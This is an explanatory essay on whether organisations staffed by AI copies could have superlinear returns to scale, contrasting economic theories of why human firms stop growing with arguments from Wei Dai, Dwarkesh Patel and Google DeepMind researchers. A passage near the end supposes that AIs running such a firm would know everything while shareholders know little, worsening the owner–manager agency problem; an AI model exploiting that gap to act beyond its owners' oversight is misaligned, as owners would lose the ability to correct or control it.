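# Superlinear returns to scale in AI systems, compared with the limits on human organisations

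## What returns to scale are and what would count as superlinear

Returns to scale describe how an organisation's output changes when all its inputs, such as staff, buildings, machines and materials, grow by the same factor. If the organisation doubles its inputs, its output may double, more than double, or less than double. HET Website's *Returns to Scale*, a reference page on the history of economic thought, describes a once common view that goes back at least to the economist Knut Wicksell in 1901. In this view, a firm gains from growing while it is small, because its people can specialise, but loses from growing once it is too unwieldy to manage. Some economists and AI researchers argue that an organisation staffed by copies of an AI system would escape the limits of human organisations, so that doubling its inputs would more than double its output.

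The workers in that argument are language models. A developer trains a model by passing huge amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its mistakes. The main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Running the finished model, called inference, takes only a few dozen chips per copy, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*. Since the weights are a file, the developer can run as many copies as its chips will hold. An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser and a memory, and the code that lets it use them to work towards a goal over many steps. A multi-agent system combines several agents.

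### The scaling exponent

In simple cases, output = constant × input^b, where b is the scaling exponent. Multiplying every input by ten multiplies output by 10^b. If b is 1, output grows in proportion to inputs and returns are constant. Returns are increasing, or superlinear, if b is above 1, and decreasing, or sublinear, if b is below 1.

An organisation that grows tenfold gets about 6.3 times the output if its exponent is 0.8, 10 times if it is 1, and about 15.8 times if it is 1.2. At a hundred times the original size, the three figures are about 40, 100 and 251. Each unit of input then yields about two and a half times what it did at the start in the superlinear organisation, and about two fifths as much in the sublinear one.

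An organisation's exponent can change as it grows, so economists also use the elasticity of scale, a local measure of roughly the percentage by which output rises when all inputs rise by one per cent from a given size. In Wicksell's account, this elasticity starts above 1 and ends below 1 as the organisation grows. An exponent of 1.2 measured between ten and a hundred workers is therefore weak evidence about returns at ten thousand.

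### More of everything, or more of one thing

Returns to scale are easy to confuse with marginal returns, which are what an extra unit of one input adds while the other inputs stay fixed. Marginal returns usually diminish eventually. For example, when more boats fish the North Sea, each boat catches less. HET Website points out that this is not evidence of decreasing returns to scale, because the sea and its fish have not increased in proportion to the boats.

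A firm can have diminishing marginal returns and superlinear returns to scale at once. If its output is capital^0.6 × labour^0.7, doubling capital alone multiplies output by 1.52, and doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.62. Doubling both multiplies it by 2.46, because the exponents add up to 1.3.

Taken strictly, the definition leaves little room for decreasing returns. Jones (2019) gives the standard argument in *Paul Romer*. A firm can double its output of computers by building an identical factory across the street, with identical workers and materials. The exponent should therefore be at least 1, unless the two factories interfere with each other or some input did not double. HET Website uses this argument against the most familiar explanation of why big firms flounder, which is that management cannot keep up. Managers are an input too, and that explanation assumes their number stays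 the same while the other inputs grow.

This disagreement is partly about words. Nobody can double a founder, so a large human firm may hit the limit whatever economists call it. But the strict definition is useful because it gives researchers a reason to look for the fixed input whenever they measure an exponent below 1. In a company of AI copies, that input might be the one person who approves the work, or the one codebase that every copy edits.

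The second factory also shows where an exponent above 1 can come from, because its owner did not have to invent the computer again. Jones, following the economist Paul Romer, calls ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at the same time. Doubling the number of factories doubles the output of computers, and improving the design as well more than doubles it. So returns are constant in the physical inputs but increasing in physical inputs and ideas together. Epoch AI argues that something similar holds for a trained model and the chips that run it.

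### Five things that share a name

Writers on AI use "superlinear" and "increasing returns" loosely. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) classes AI systems' high fixed cost, low copying cost, capacity to serve many users at once and improvement through use all as possible increasing returns to scale. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) explains economies of scale as output growing faster than input, which is the definition of increasing returns.

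Gelles and Mitchell (1996), in *Returns to Scale and Economies of Scale*, complained that even economics textbooks kept making mistakes about how returns to scale relate to economies of scale. *The Equivalence of Economies and Returns to Scale Revisited* (2013) objected that most textbooks still presented increasing returns as necessary for economies of scale, when they are only sufficient.

At least five different things go by these names, and each can occur without the others.

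Economies of scale are a fall in the average cost of a unit as output rises, often because a fixed cost is spread over more units. Say a company spends $100 million writing a program and $1 on each copy it delivers. Ten million copies cost it $11 each, and a billion cost it $1.10 each. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) notes that frontier AI is an extreme case of this cost structure, because training is very expensive and serving one more user is cheap. But delivering copies has constant returns, so the effect of the fixed cost shrinks as output grows. Doubling total spending from $110 million to $220 million takes the company from 10 million copies to 120 million, while doubling it from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion takes it from 1 billion to 2.1 billion, barely more than double. With a true exponent of 1.2, each doubling of spending would multiply output by about 2.3 at any scale.

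Average cost can fall even when returns in production are decreasing. With an exponent of 0.9, doubling the inputs multiplies output by 1.87. If suppliers discount the larger order by 20%, the total cost rises by a factor of only 1.6, and each unit of output costs about 14% less.

HET Website uses an oil pipeline as an example of increasing returns in production with no fixed cost. Doubling the pipeline's circumference takes twice the steel, if the wall thickness stays the same, but lets it hold four times the oil, which is an exponent of 2. Average cost need not fall, though. If the order were large enough to triple the price of steel, each barrel of capacity would cost 50% more.

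Network effects concern a product's value to its users rather than its production cost. Ten telephone subscribers can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so a telephone becomes more useful as other people buy one, even if every handset costs the same to build. A pipeline does not become more useful in this way when others are built nearby.

Adding members to a team can raise output substantially while returns stay far from superlinear. If one proofreader finds half the errors in a text, and a second, working independently, finds half of those the first missed, together they catch 75%. Doubling the staff has multiplied the result by 1.5, which is an exponent of 0.58. Xian and colleagues say the central design question for agent teams is whether the gain from several specialised agents outweighs the extra failures from miscoordination. Even when it does, the team's exponent can be well below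 1.

Growth that speeds up over time (2% a year in one decade, 3% in the next, 4% in the one after) is also distinct from increasing returns to scale, which compare output at different sizes. Constant returns are enough for steady exponential growth. In the simplest model that Jones describes, output is A times the stock of capital, so the exponent is exactly 1. A share s of output becomes new capital, a share δ of the capital wears out, and the economy grows at the rate sA − δ. With A at 0.3, s at 20% and δ at 4%, growth is 2% a year as long as these values hold. If a country raised s a little every year, its growth would speed up under constant returns until it was saving all its output. A company that builds one wide pipeline and then stops building has increasing returns but no growth. Increasing returns and accelerating growth occur together when output feeds back into the inputs, as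 in Epoch AI's toy model of an economy where AI makes the chips it runs on.

### One system, several exponents

An exponent relates a particular measure of input to a particular measure of output, so changing either measure can change the exponent.

Suppose an AI service's only input is computing power, or compute. Using ten times as much compute raises the share of steps its model gets right on a standard test from 90% to 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the length of task the model can manage. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single error ruins the task, the model can finish tasks of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. For a 50% success rate, that is 6.6 steps at 90% accuracy and 69 steps at 99%. Suppose also that customers pay in proportion to task length, and that the service starts with revenue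 of 10 and computing costs of 9. The tenfold increase in compute raises those costs to 90.

| Measure | Before | With ten times the compute | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (steps correct) | 90% | 99% | 0.04 |
| Error rate, as steps per error | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Length of task finished half the time | 6.6 steps | 69 steps | 1.02 |
| Revenue | 10 | 105 | 1.02 |
| Profit | 1 | 15 | 1.17 |

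The service's returns are superlinear when measured by profit (the bottom row), even though its test score (the top row) has almost stopped improving. People can argue for a long time about whether AI has "diminishing returns" if one side means test scores and the other means profit.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes accuracy stays constant through the task and the model never corrects a mistake. In their experiments, the first assumption did not hold for models that answered without reasoning step by step. These models became less accurate as a task went on, partly because earlier errors still in their context made new ones more likely. The tasks a model can complete can therefore be shorter than the formula predicts, or longer if the model corrects its own mistakes.

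The same split appears in real cases. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) starts from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of that error, it rises as the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling accuracy takes about a million times as much compute. The essay says financial returns might still grow faster than linearly, though it does not measure them. Both could be true because accuracy and financial returns are different outputs. Studies of universities and other research bodies have a related weakness. Many use data envelopment analysis, which rates each institution against the best performers in the sample. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that the method's results are sensitive to the analyst's choice of inputs and outputs.

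Money is the least reliable unit because prices change. If a competitor forced the invented service to halve its price per step, revenue would rise 5.2 times instead of 10.5, for an exponent of 0.72. The profit of 15 would become a loss of 38, although the model would be just as good as before. Moggi makes a similar objection to revenue per employee, which exceeds $1 million at Microsoft and Alphabet and is around $2 million at the chip designer NVIDIA. Moggi reads such figures largely as signs of pricing power and control over scarce technology, not as a measure of output. Revenue per employee also counts only staff as an input, so a company that buys data centres faster than it hires can raise the figure every year while the return on all its inputs together falls.

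## Theory: why human organisations lose efficiency as they grow

If a second, identical factory doubles a firm's output, something other than production itself must explain why large organisations lose efficiency. Economists and engineers have proposed several causes. Some would remain even if people communicated perfectly, and others even if everyone wanted the same things.

### Why one firm does not do everything

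Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices already coordinate production, and why, if firms do it better, one big firm does not produce everything. He argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers have to find the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of those contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

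Coase gave three reasons why this saving runs out. The cost of organising one more transaction inside the firm may rise as the firm grows. The entrepreneur, Coase's word for whoever directs the resources, may make more mistakes about where to use them. And some inputs may cost a large firm more, for example because able managers would rather run a small business than a department. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as buying on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it.

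Suppose a market transaction costs 10 in searching and haggling, while organising one inside the firm costs 4 at first and 1 more for every hundred transactions already there. The firm stops growing at 600 transactions. The telephone then cuts the starting cost of organising from 4 to 2. If it also cuts the cost of a market transaction to 9, the firm grows to 700 transactions, but if it cuts that cost to 6, the firm shrinks to 400. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger, but conceded in a note that it could do the opposite.

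Coase called the first two reasons "diminishing returns to management" and thought that they get worse as a firm's transactions become more scattered and more varied. He credited the Cambridge economist Austin Robinson with noticing this earlier, and cited Robinson's 1934 article on management and the size of firms in The Economic Journal for a fuller treatment. Antidismal's *The division of labour and the firm* (2016) recounts that Robinson, in an earlier book, had explained a firm's best size by five factors: technique, management, finance, marketing and the risk of fluctuations. Each factor has its own optimum size, and a firm has to reconcile them. For example, the best machines may require a larger plant than one management can run well. Cristiano's *Theories of the Firm in England Before Coase* (2015) describes Robinson as one of several English economists who rejected the popular view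 that bigger firms are always more efficient.

None of this explains why organising costs must rise steeply enough to stop a firm from growing. The economist Oliver Williamson later wrote in *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988) that this line of thought began as the tautology that firms stop growing when further growth is no longer profitable.

### Losses that multiply with depth

Williamson had tried to supply a mechanism two decades earlier. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) he assumed that a manager can supervise only so many people, so a growing firm has to add layers, and that something gets lost at every layer. Let s be the span of control, the number of subordinates each manager directly supervises. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. With n levels, counting the owner at the top and the production workers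 at the bottom, the firm has s^(n−1) production workers and

output = (a × s)^(n−1).

Suppose each manager supervises five people and 90% of the intended effort survives each handover of instructions. A firm with three levels has 25 production workers and two handovers, so 81% (0.9²) of the intended effort survives, and output is 20.25 instead of 25. A firm with six levels has 3,125 production workers and five handovers, so only 59% survives, and output is about 1,845 instead of 3,125.

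With production workers as the input, the scaling exponent is 1 + ln(*a*)/ln(*s*), which is about 0.93 here. This mild penalty can still stop a firm from growing. Each new layer multiplies the wage bill by about 5 but output by only 4.5, so the wage cost per unit rises by about 11%. If wages take 60% of the selling price when the firm has three levels, it loses money by the eighth. Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that the limit on size disappears as *a* approaches 1, and that Williamson took *a* as given instead of deriving it.

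Williamson gave two reasons to think that a is below 1. The first comes from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch of an owl, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. The second is that the top executive was already busy before the firm expanded, so she can learn about the new parts only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Selfish subordinates make the loss worse, but *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's remark that it will exist even if subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives.

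Researchers dispute whether losses compound like this. In 1980, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller built a model in which monitoring corrects errors and firms can grow without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it because no copy can be more faithful than the original. That is true of a message passed on only by word of mouth, but a manager can get information directly by visiting the shop floor or reading a customer's letter. She has time to do this in only a few cases, so Williamson's argument about limited capacity seems stronger than his argument about compounding losses.

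### Pairs of people

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes existing staff away from their work. Suppose five programmers have ten weeks of work left, and their manager adds five more. If each newcomer takes up one veteran's whole time for six weeks, no work gets done until the training ends. The ten people then need five weeks to finish, so the project takes 11 weeks instead of 10. If thirty weeks of work had been left, adding the same five people would have cut the time to 21 weeks. Some work also cannot be split, because one step has to wait for another.

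Brooks also points out that if everyone on a team of n people has to talk to everyone else to coordinate, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs. That is 10 pairs for 5 people, 45 for 10 people and 1,225 for 50 people. Suppose each pair needs half an hour a week, out of a 40-hour week. Each member of a team of 5 then loses 2 hours, and each member of a team of 50 loses 24.5. The team's total time left for other work peaks at about 820 hours with 40 people and falls to 775 with 50. In Williamson's model, by contrast, a larger firm always produces more than a smaller one as long as a × s is above 1.

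Hierarchy avoids most of this growth. If the 50 people are split into ten teams of five and only the team leaders talk across teams, there are 10 pairs inside each team and 45 among the leaders, or 145 in all. A strict chain of command needs only 49 links. But with the ten teams, a message between ordinary members of different teams is handed over three times, and at Williamson's 0.9 per handover only 73% of it arrives. Managers can therefore reduce the number of links, which was Brooks's concern, by accepting more of the information loss Williamson described, and they usually should.

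The exchange works only if most of the dependencies fall inside teams. Klein and Wieczorek, who run a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents, make the equivalent point about software components in *The Headless Firm* (2026). With a shared standard, each component connects once to the standard instead of once to every other component, so the number of connections grows in proportion to the number of components. But somebody still has to check that the components work together, and if the tasks make many of them depend on each other, the work of checking can again grow with the number of pairs.

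### Free riding and supervision

Brooks's argument applies even when everyone on the team does their best. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers people who would prefer not to, in a team where nobody can observe how hard each member works, only what the team produces. Holmström proved that if the members always divide the whole output among themselves, no rule for dividing it leads them all to put in the efficient amount of effort.

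*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives the full proof, which can be illustrated with numbers. At the efficient level of effort, a member who slacks off a little saves about as much in effort as the team loses in output. Suppose both are worth $100. To deter the slacking, that member's pay must fall by at least $100. But nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by that much. In a team of ten, total pay must therefore fall by at least $1,000, but a team that shares out everything it earns can cut it by only the $100 of lost output.

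In a simple model, a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts, the members share it equally, and effort e reduces a member's payoff by e²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, but a member of a team of n receives only 1/n of what another unit of effort adds, and so chooses an effort of 1/n. Total output is then 1 whatever the team's size, so the scaling exponent is zero.

The team can solve this problem by letting money go to an outsider. Suppose the members receive a fixed sum if they reach the efficient output and nothing if they miss it, while an outside owner keeps the rest. Any member who slacks then loses their own payment, so nobody gains by slacking. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason for having owners than as a limit on size, and it applies equally to teams of two and two thousand. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) addresses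 size directly. It shows that when an employer sees only joint output, small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones.

An owner can hire supervisors to watch the workers, but someone must then watch the supervisors. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, found that whether this limits the firm's size depends on whether workers know when they are being watched. If they do, they work only during those hours, so each hour of work requires an hour of supervision from every layer above. An owner who supervises for 40 hours a week gets 40 hours of production, however many layers she adds. If checks are unannounced, one person can keep several others working. If the owner can keep ten people working, each of those ten can do the same, and the firm can add layers without limit. The only condition is that the owner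 earns more by supervising workers than by doing the work herself.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dismiss this result as resting on "brave additional assumptions" and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Mookherjee, surveying the later literature, considers it robust to many more realistic variations. Economists have recovered a limit by adding something to the model. Yingyi Qian assumed in 1994 that every supervisor's effort multiplies the firm's revenue directly, which brings back Williamson's compounding, though Mookherjee objects that nothing explains why it should. Supervisors who take bribes from the people they supervise can limit a firm that grows by adding layers, but apparently not one that grows sideways and has neighbouring supervisors check each other. In the model of McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, the costs of operating the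 hierarchy do limit the firm. Conflicting interests plainly cost large organisations something. But theorists have found it surprisingly hard to show that these costs must grow faster than the organisation.

### Knowledge that moves up and knowledge that stays put

*Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models managers as specialists who answer questions. Production workers learn to solve common problems and pass rare ones up to the specialists. Suppose each worker meets 40 problems a week, solves 36 and refers 4. A specialist working 40 hours a week can support ten workers if each referral takes an hour, or twenty if it takes half an hour.

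Size is an advantage in this arrangement. Ten workers may meet too few cases of a rare fault to justify training anyone to fix it, while a thousand workers meet enough to keep a specialist busy all week. Training the specialist is a fixed cost that a larger firm spreads over more problems. The time it takes to find the right specialist and explain the problem holds the firm back.

Friedrich Hayek thought that much of the most valuable knowledge would never reach the specialist. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about central planning of a whole economy, argues that production depends on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship, an idle machine or a buyer in a hurry. This knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot. It goes out of date quickly, and statistics sent to the centre leave it out. Prices let people coordinate without collecting this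 knowledge centrally. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

The argument also applies to firms because, as Coase noted, a businessman who arranges the relations between his departments is a planner too. It is less clear how far it applies. A large firm can give its branch managers budgets and let them decide how to use them, so that decisions are made by the people with the relevant knowledge. But the firm then has to make sure the managers use this freedom for its benefit, which brings back the incentive problem.

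### Merging without meddling

Williamson himself raised a puzzle that threatens most of these theories. As Holmstrom and Tirole (1987) describe it in *The Theory of the Firm*, if two firms merge and carry on exactly as before, with headquarters stepping in only when that is obviously profitable, the merged firm does at least as well as the two separate ones, and sometimes better. If this is repeated with every pair of firms, nothing stops one firm from absorbing the economy.

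Holmstrom and Tirole conclude that selective intervention, in which headquarters steps in only when doing so helps, must sometimes be impossible. Control loss and pairwise conversation do not explain why, because headquarters could withhold the instructions that would get garbled, and the two halves of a merged firm had no need to talk before the merger. Holmstrom and Tirole look for the reason in contracts, which cannot cover every future event. Whoever owns the assets decides in the cases the contract leaves open, and people act with that in mind. Suppose the owner of an independent workshop can spend 10 on an improvement worth 15, and does so. After a merger, headquarters owns the machines and can claim half the gain, so she would get back only 7.5 and no longer has reason to spend the 10. Headquarters may want to promise to leave such gains alone, but no contract can list every improvement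 in advance.

This answer works only if the workshop manager and headquarters want different things. If they don't, the puzzle remains, because a large organisation should be able to match a collection of small ones.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites 1993 work by the economist Roy Radner as showing that a firm can have increasing returns to scale if it organises its information processing efficiently. Adding up sales figures illustrates why the centre of a large firm need not be overwhelmed by information. One clerk needs 1,023 additions, one after another, to total the sales of 1,024 branches. If 512 clerks add the figures in pairs, then add the subtotals in pairs, and so on, the job takes ten rounds. A firm with 1,024 times as many branches needs 1,024 times as many clerks, but the job takes only twice as long, at twenty rounds.

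That alone does not make returns superlinear, because the number of clerks grows with the number of branches. Returns become superlinear when the result is worth more to a larger firm. Imas and colleagues also cite Robert Wilson's 1975 work on informational economies of scale, in which the whole organisation can share what one part has learned. For example, a forecast of next winter's demand costs the same to prepare for a thousand shops as for ten.

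Addition, however, is unusually easy to divide among people, because a subtotal contains everything needed to calculate the grand total. A one-line summary of a customer's complaint may omit the detail that mattered. How much efficiency a firm loses as it grows depends heavily on whether the information its decisions require can be summarised without losing important details.

### Free messages, shared goals and unlimited attention

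The theories predict different results if human limitations were removed one at a time. Few of these authors made such predictions themselves, so most entries below are inferences from their assumptions. A "free" message is one that takes no time and arrives complete.

| Theory | Messages are free | Everyone has the same goals | Attention is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coase's boundary of the firm | Firms grow or shrink, depending on whether organising or trading gets cheaper faster | Haggling disappears from markets too; mistakes still limit firms | Only dearer inputs limit firms |
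| Williamson's control loss | Garbling stops, but the top still has to drop detail | The loss is smaller but still compounds | One manager can direct everyone, so layers disappear |
| Brooks's late projects | Talking costs nothing; newcomers still have to learn | No change | Talking no longer crowds out work; some steps still have to wait for others |
| Holmström's teams | No change while effort stays hidden | Free riding stops | No change unless someone can observe effort |
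| Calvo and Wellisz's supervision | No change, since reports to the owner are already free | Nobody needs supervising | The owner can watch everyone |
| Garicano's referrals | Specialists spend time only on solving problems | No change | One specialist can serve any number of workers |
| Hayek's local knowledge | The centre learns whatever people can put into words | Little change | The centre can use all it hears, but not what nobody can express |
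| Selective intervention | Headquarters knows when to step in, but still cannot bind itself | Merging never hurts | As with free messages |
| Radner's processing | Delay falls to the time spent calculating | No change | One person can process everything |

If everyone in an organisation had the same goals, its incentive problems would disappear, but nearly all its other problems would remain. Holmstrom and Tirole also observe that processing information takes time and effort even when people share the organisation's aims. Unlimited attention would help far more, because it would remove the reason for having layers of management.

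The case of free communication is the hardest to judge. Mookherjee sets out a standard theorem, the Revelation Principle, which assumes that communicating and processing information are free, that the owner can commit to a complete contract, and that the others do not collude. Under these assumptions, a centre that collects every report and issues every instruction can do at least as well as any arrangement that delegates, so Hayek's objection fails. But free processing is close to unlimited attention, and the assumptions exclude knowledge that its holder cannot put into words.

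Reducing the time managers spend supervising each worker to almost zero may also have a very different effect from eliminating it. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models technology that steadily reduces the time spent on routine supervision, while some decisions still need the manager, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If routine supervision takes no time and these decisions take a fraction f of the manager's time per worker, one manager can supervise at most 1/f workers. If f is 2%, the limit is 50 workers, however good the technology becomes. The number can grow without limit only if f is zero. Farach assumes that some decisions will always need the manager and does not measure how much time they take.

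## Theory: why organisations of AI copies might keep gaining from size

An AI company might be able to give all its members the same goals, which no human organisation can do. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) imagines a company whose workers are all AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), each trying to do what the chief executive wants. Dai argues that sharing goals in this way would let companies grow far larger than they do now.

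### Workers who share one person's goals

Many industries have large economies of scale, but their companies eventually stop growing. Dai attributed this to coordination costs, which rise faster than the number of people and come mostly from differences in values. Employees look after their own careers, hide bad news and haggle over budgets, and somebody has to monitor them. If every worker wanted what the chief executive wants, those costs would disappear. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI couldn't run the whole economy, and thought some countries might try it.

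One of the gains on Dai's list comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose only one company makes a certain engine, at a cost of 20, and only one other company can turn it into a generator, at no cost beyond the engine. No generators sell at a price of 100, and each price cut of 1 adds one sale. The engine maker does best by charging 60, and the generator maker then does best by charging 80, so they sell 20 generators and earn 1,200 between them. A merged company would charge 60, sell 40 and earn 1,600. Buyers and owners both gain, but the merged company needs twice as many engines to make twice as many generators, so returns in production are still constant.

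A reader replied under the essay that shared goals would not remove information asymmetry, the problem that some people know things others don't. Dai answered that this involves two separate problems. The first is that people with conflicting interests hide information. A buyer will not tell a seller the most she would pay, for example, because the seller would then charge it. Copies with the same goals have no such reason to lie, so they can ask each other. The second is getting facts from the copies that know them to the copies that need them. Copies would still face this problem, but Dai thought it much smaller. The reader had worked in large companies and shared their goals, but had found their plans too big and complicated to understand. The reader later agreed that conflicts of interest were the bigger problem, while Dai admitted to some remaining doubt.

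Dai also had a fallback, taken from the economist Robin Hanson. If the whole plan is too complicated, the company can run each division as a separate business, with the chief executive stepping in only on the rare occasions when that helps. Holmstrom and Tirole thought such selective intervention must sometimes be impossible, because headquarters cannot promise to leave a division's gains alone. This objection fails if the copies really share a goal, because they would not care which division kept the gains.

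But a large company that behaves like a collection of small ones only matches their combined output, which gives a scaling exponent of 1. The exponent rises above 1 only if the parts make each other more productive.

### Copying, merging, scaling and evolving

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes several ways organisations of AI copies might keep gaining from size. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. His running example is a Google staffed by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

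An AI firm could copy the inputs that a human firm cannot double. Google has one Pichai and about 30,000 middle managers. Patel would replace all of those managers with copies of an AI Pichai, which could also review every code change and answer every customer. The company could also copy its best engineers, or a whole team that has worked well together. It could train them much more deeply than any human employee, because it would spread the cost over thousands of copies. Copying alone, though, only removes the fixed input that was holding the exponent below 1.

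Merging what the copies learn could bring larger gains. In Patel's firm, a central model learns from everything the copies see and sends out new copies that have all of that knowledge. Suppose that each of 100 copies discovers a different trick, which saves any copy that knows it a minute a day. If the copies don't share their tricks, the company saves 100 minutes a day. If they do, it saves 10,000. With 200 copies the shared saving is 40,000 minutes, so doubling the copies quadruples the saving. The saving grows this fast only while the copies keep finding different tricks. If there are only 100 to find, 200 copies save 20,000 minutes, and the saving grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

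Merging also reduces the total amount of processing, which perfect communication alone does not. Patel expects copies to exchange latent representations, the numbers a model computes with internally, and so to have "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But each copy still has to process what it receives. If 1,000 copies each write 10,000 words a day and all of them read everything, they read about 10 billion words a day in total, and doubling the number of copies quadruples the reading. A central model that learns from all of it once reads 10 million words a day, and doubling the number of copies only doubles its reading. Patel notes in a footnote that a narrow channel may be useful, since it forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

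Merging could even spread skills that nobody can put into words. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, point out that a model, like an experienced lawyer, may know more than it can explain, but that copying its weights passes the skill on anyway. That answers part of Hayek's objection to central planning. However, what a copy learns during a job may exist only in its working memory, in which case somebody still has to train it into the shared weights.

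Patel uses "scaling" to mean applying far more computation to the decisions that matter most. He thinks it would be worthwhile for Google to spend $100 billion a year running the model that acts as its chief executive. A decision that raises profit by 1% is worth $1 million to a company with $100 million in profit and $1 billion to one with $100 billion. If the decision takes both companies the same amount of computation, the larger one gains a thousand times as much from it. The advantage is smaller if the larger company's decisions are harder.

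The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Patel quotes, asked why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that they are made of people, who cannot be copied. An AI firm could copy itself whole, try a hundred variations and keep the best. Evolving in this way could make firms much better over time without giving them increasing returns to scale, because a firm could do it while staying the same size.

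Again following Branwen, Patel argues that internal planning may beat the market for a while but needs a slower, unbiased check from outside, which profits and losses provide. He therefore does not conclude that one firm must take over the economy. A carmaker that owns a steelworks can compare its costs with the market price of steel, but if it owned every steelworks, there would be no market price, and it could waste steel for years without noticing. Patel adds that the firm's shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now, while the AIs running it would know everything. The principal-agent problem would disappear between managers and workers but get worse between managers and owners.

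### A threshold in coordination

Patel gives no estimate of how much these advantages would add up to. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, have a formula in which one number decides whether a firm keeps gaining from size. They distinguish competence, how good workers are at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, how well they work together. In a firm of m workers with competence L and average coordination y,

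output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m), where φ = 7/4.

The factor e^(φm/(1+m)) is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off at about 5.75. The factor (1+m)^y is the gain from workers building on each other's work, and 1/(1+m) is the loss from splitting their attention among more colleagues. The product of these last two factors is (1+m)^(y−1), which shrinks as the firm grows if y is below 1.

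One more worker raises the logarithm of the gain from dividing work by φ/(1+m)², and the net loss from coordination lowers it by (1−y)/(1+m). Output per worker peaks where the two are equal, at a best size of

m* = φ/(1−y) − 1.

Competence does not appear in this expression. Doubling L doubles output at every size, so better workers make a firm more productive without making it larger. The table sets L at 1.

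| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per worker at best size | With 1,000 workers | With 1,000,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.96 | about 43 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.05 | no limit | no maximum | 8.1 | 11.5 |

In a very large firm, dividing work more finely brings no further gain, and total output grows in proportion to m^y. The coordination parameter y is then the scaling exponent. Doubling such a firm multiplies its output by 1.68 if y is 0.75 and by 2.07 if y is 1.05. Even when y is less than 1, returns are superlinear below the best size, as in Wicksell's account of small firms.

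When y is above 1, workers gain more from each other's work than they lose in attention, so a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI that has crossed this threshold supercooperative. Firm size changes suddenly at the threshold, but efficiency changes gradually. With y at 0.99, a firm of 43 workers produces only about 1.6% less per worker than one of 174, and the smaller firm could easily make up the difference by being a little closer to its customers. With y at 1.05, a firm a thousand times larger than another large firm produces only about 41% more per worker.

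The model's economy has fourteen people and an AI that anyone can copy for a running cost of 1 per copy. Six of the people are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six are writers with the opposite scores, and two are coordinators, who are poor at both but raise the average coordination of their firm. Competence depends heavily on the weaker skill, so a coder or a writer alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of both has 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would be more competent than any of these people working alone but less competent than the team. More copies would not raise the AI's competence, because they all have the same strengths.

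Imas and colleagues work through four regimes:

- Minimal AGI roughly matches the average person in competence and coordination. AI firms do best with about seven copies. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but the wages of coders and writers fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and those of coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30.
- Supercompetent AI beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than before. Each copy produces more, and the best size is still about seven. Coordinators now earn more than coders and writers (0.48 against 0.39), because they make very productive copies work together better.
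- Supercooperative AI has y above 1 but does not beat the best people at every task. One giant AI firm takes over the large market, while people still work in a smaller one. Some coordinators lose their jobs.
- Artificial superintelligence beats everyone at everything and has y above 1. A giant AI firm again supplies the large market. Coders and writers still find work in the small one, but coordinators do not.

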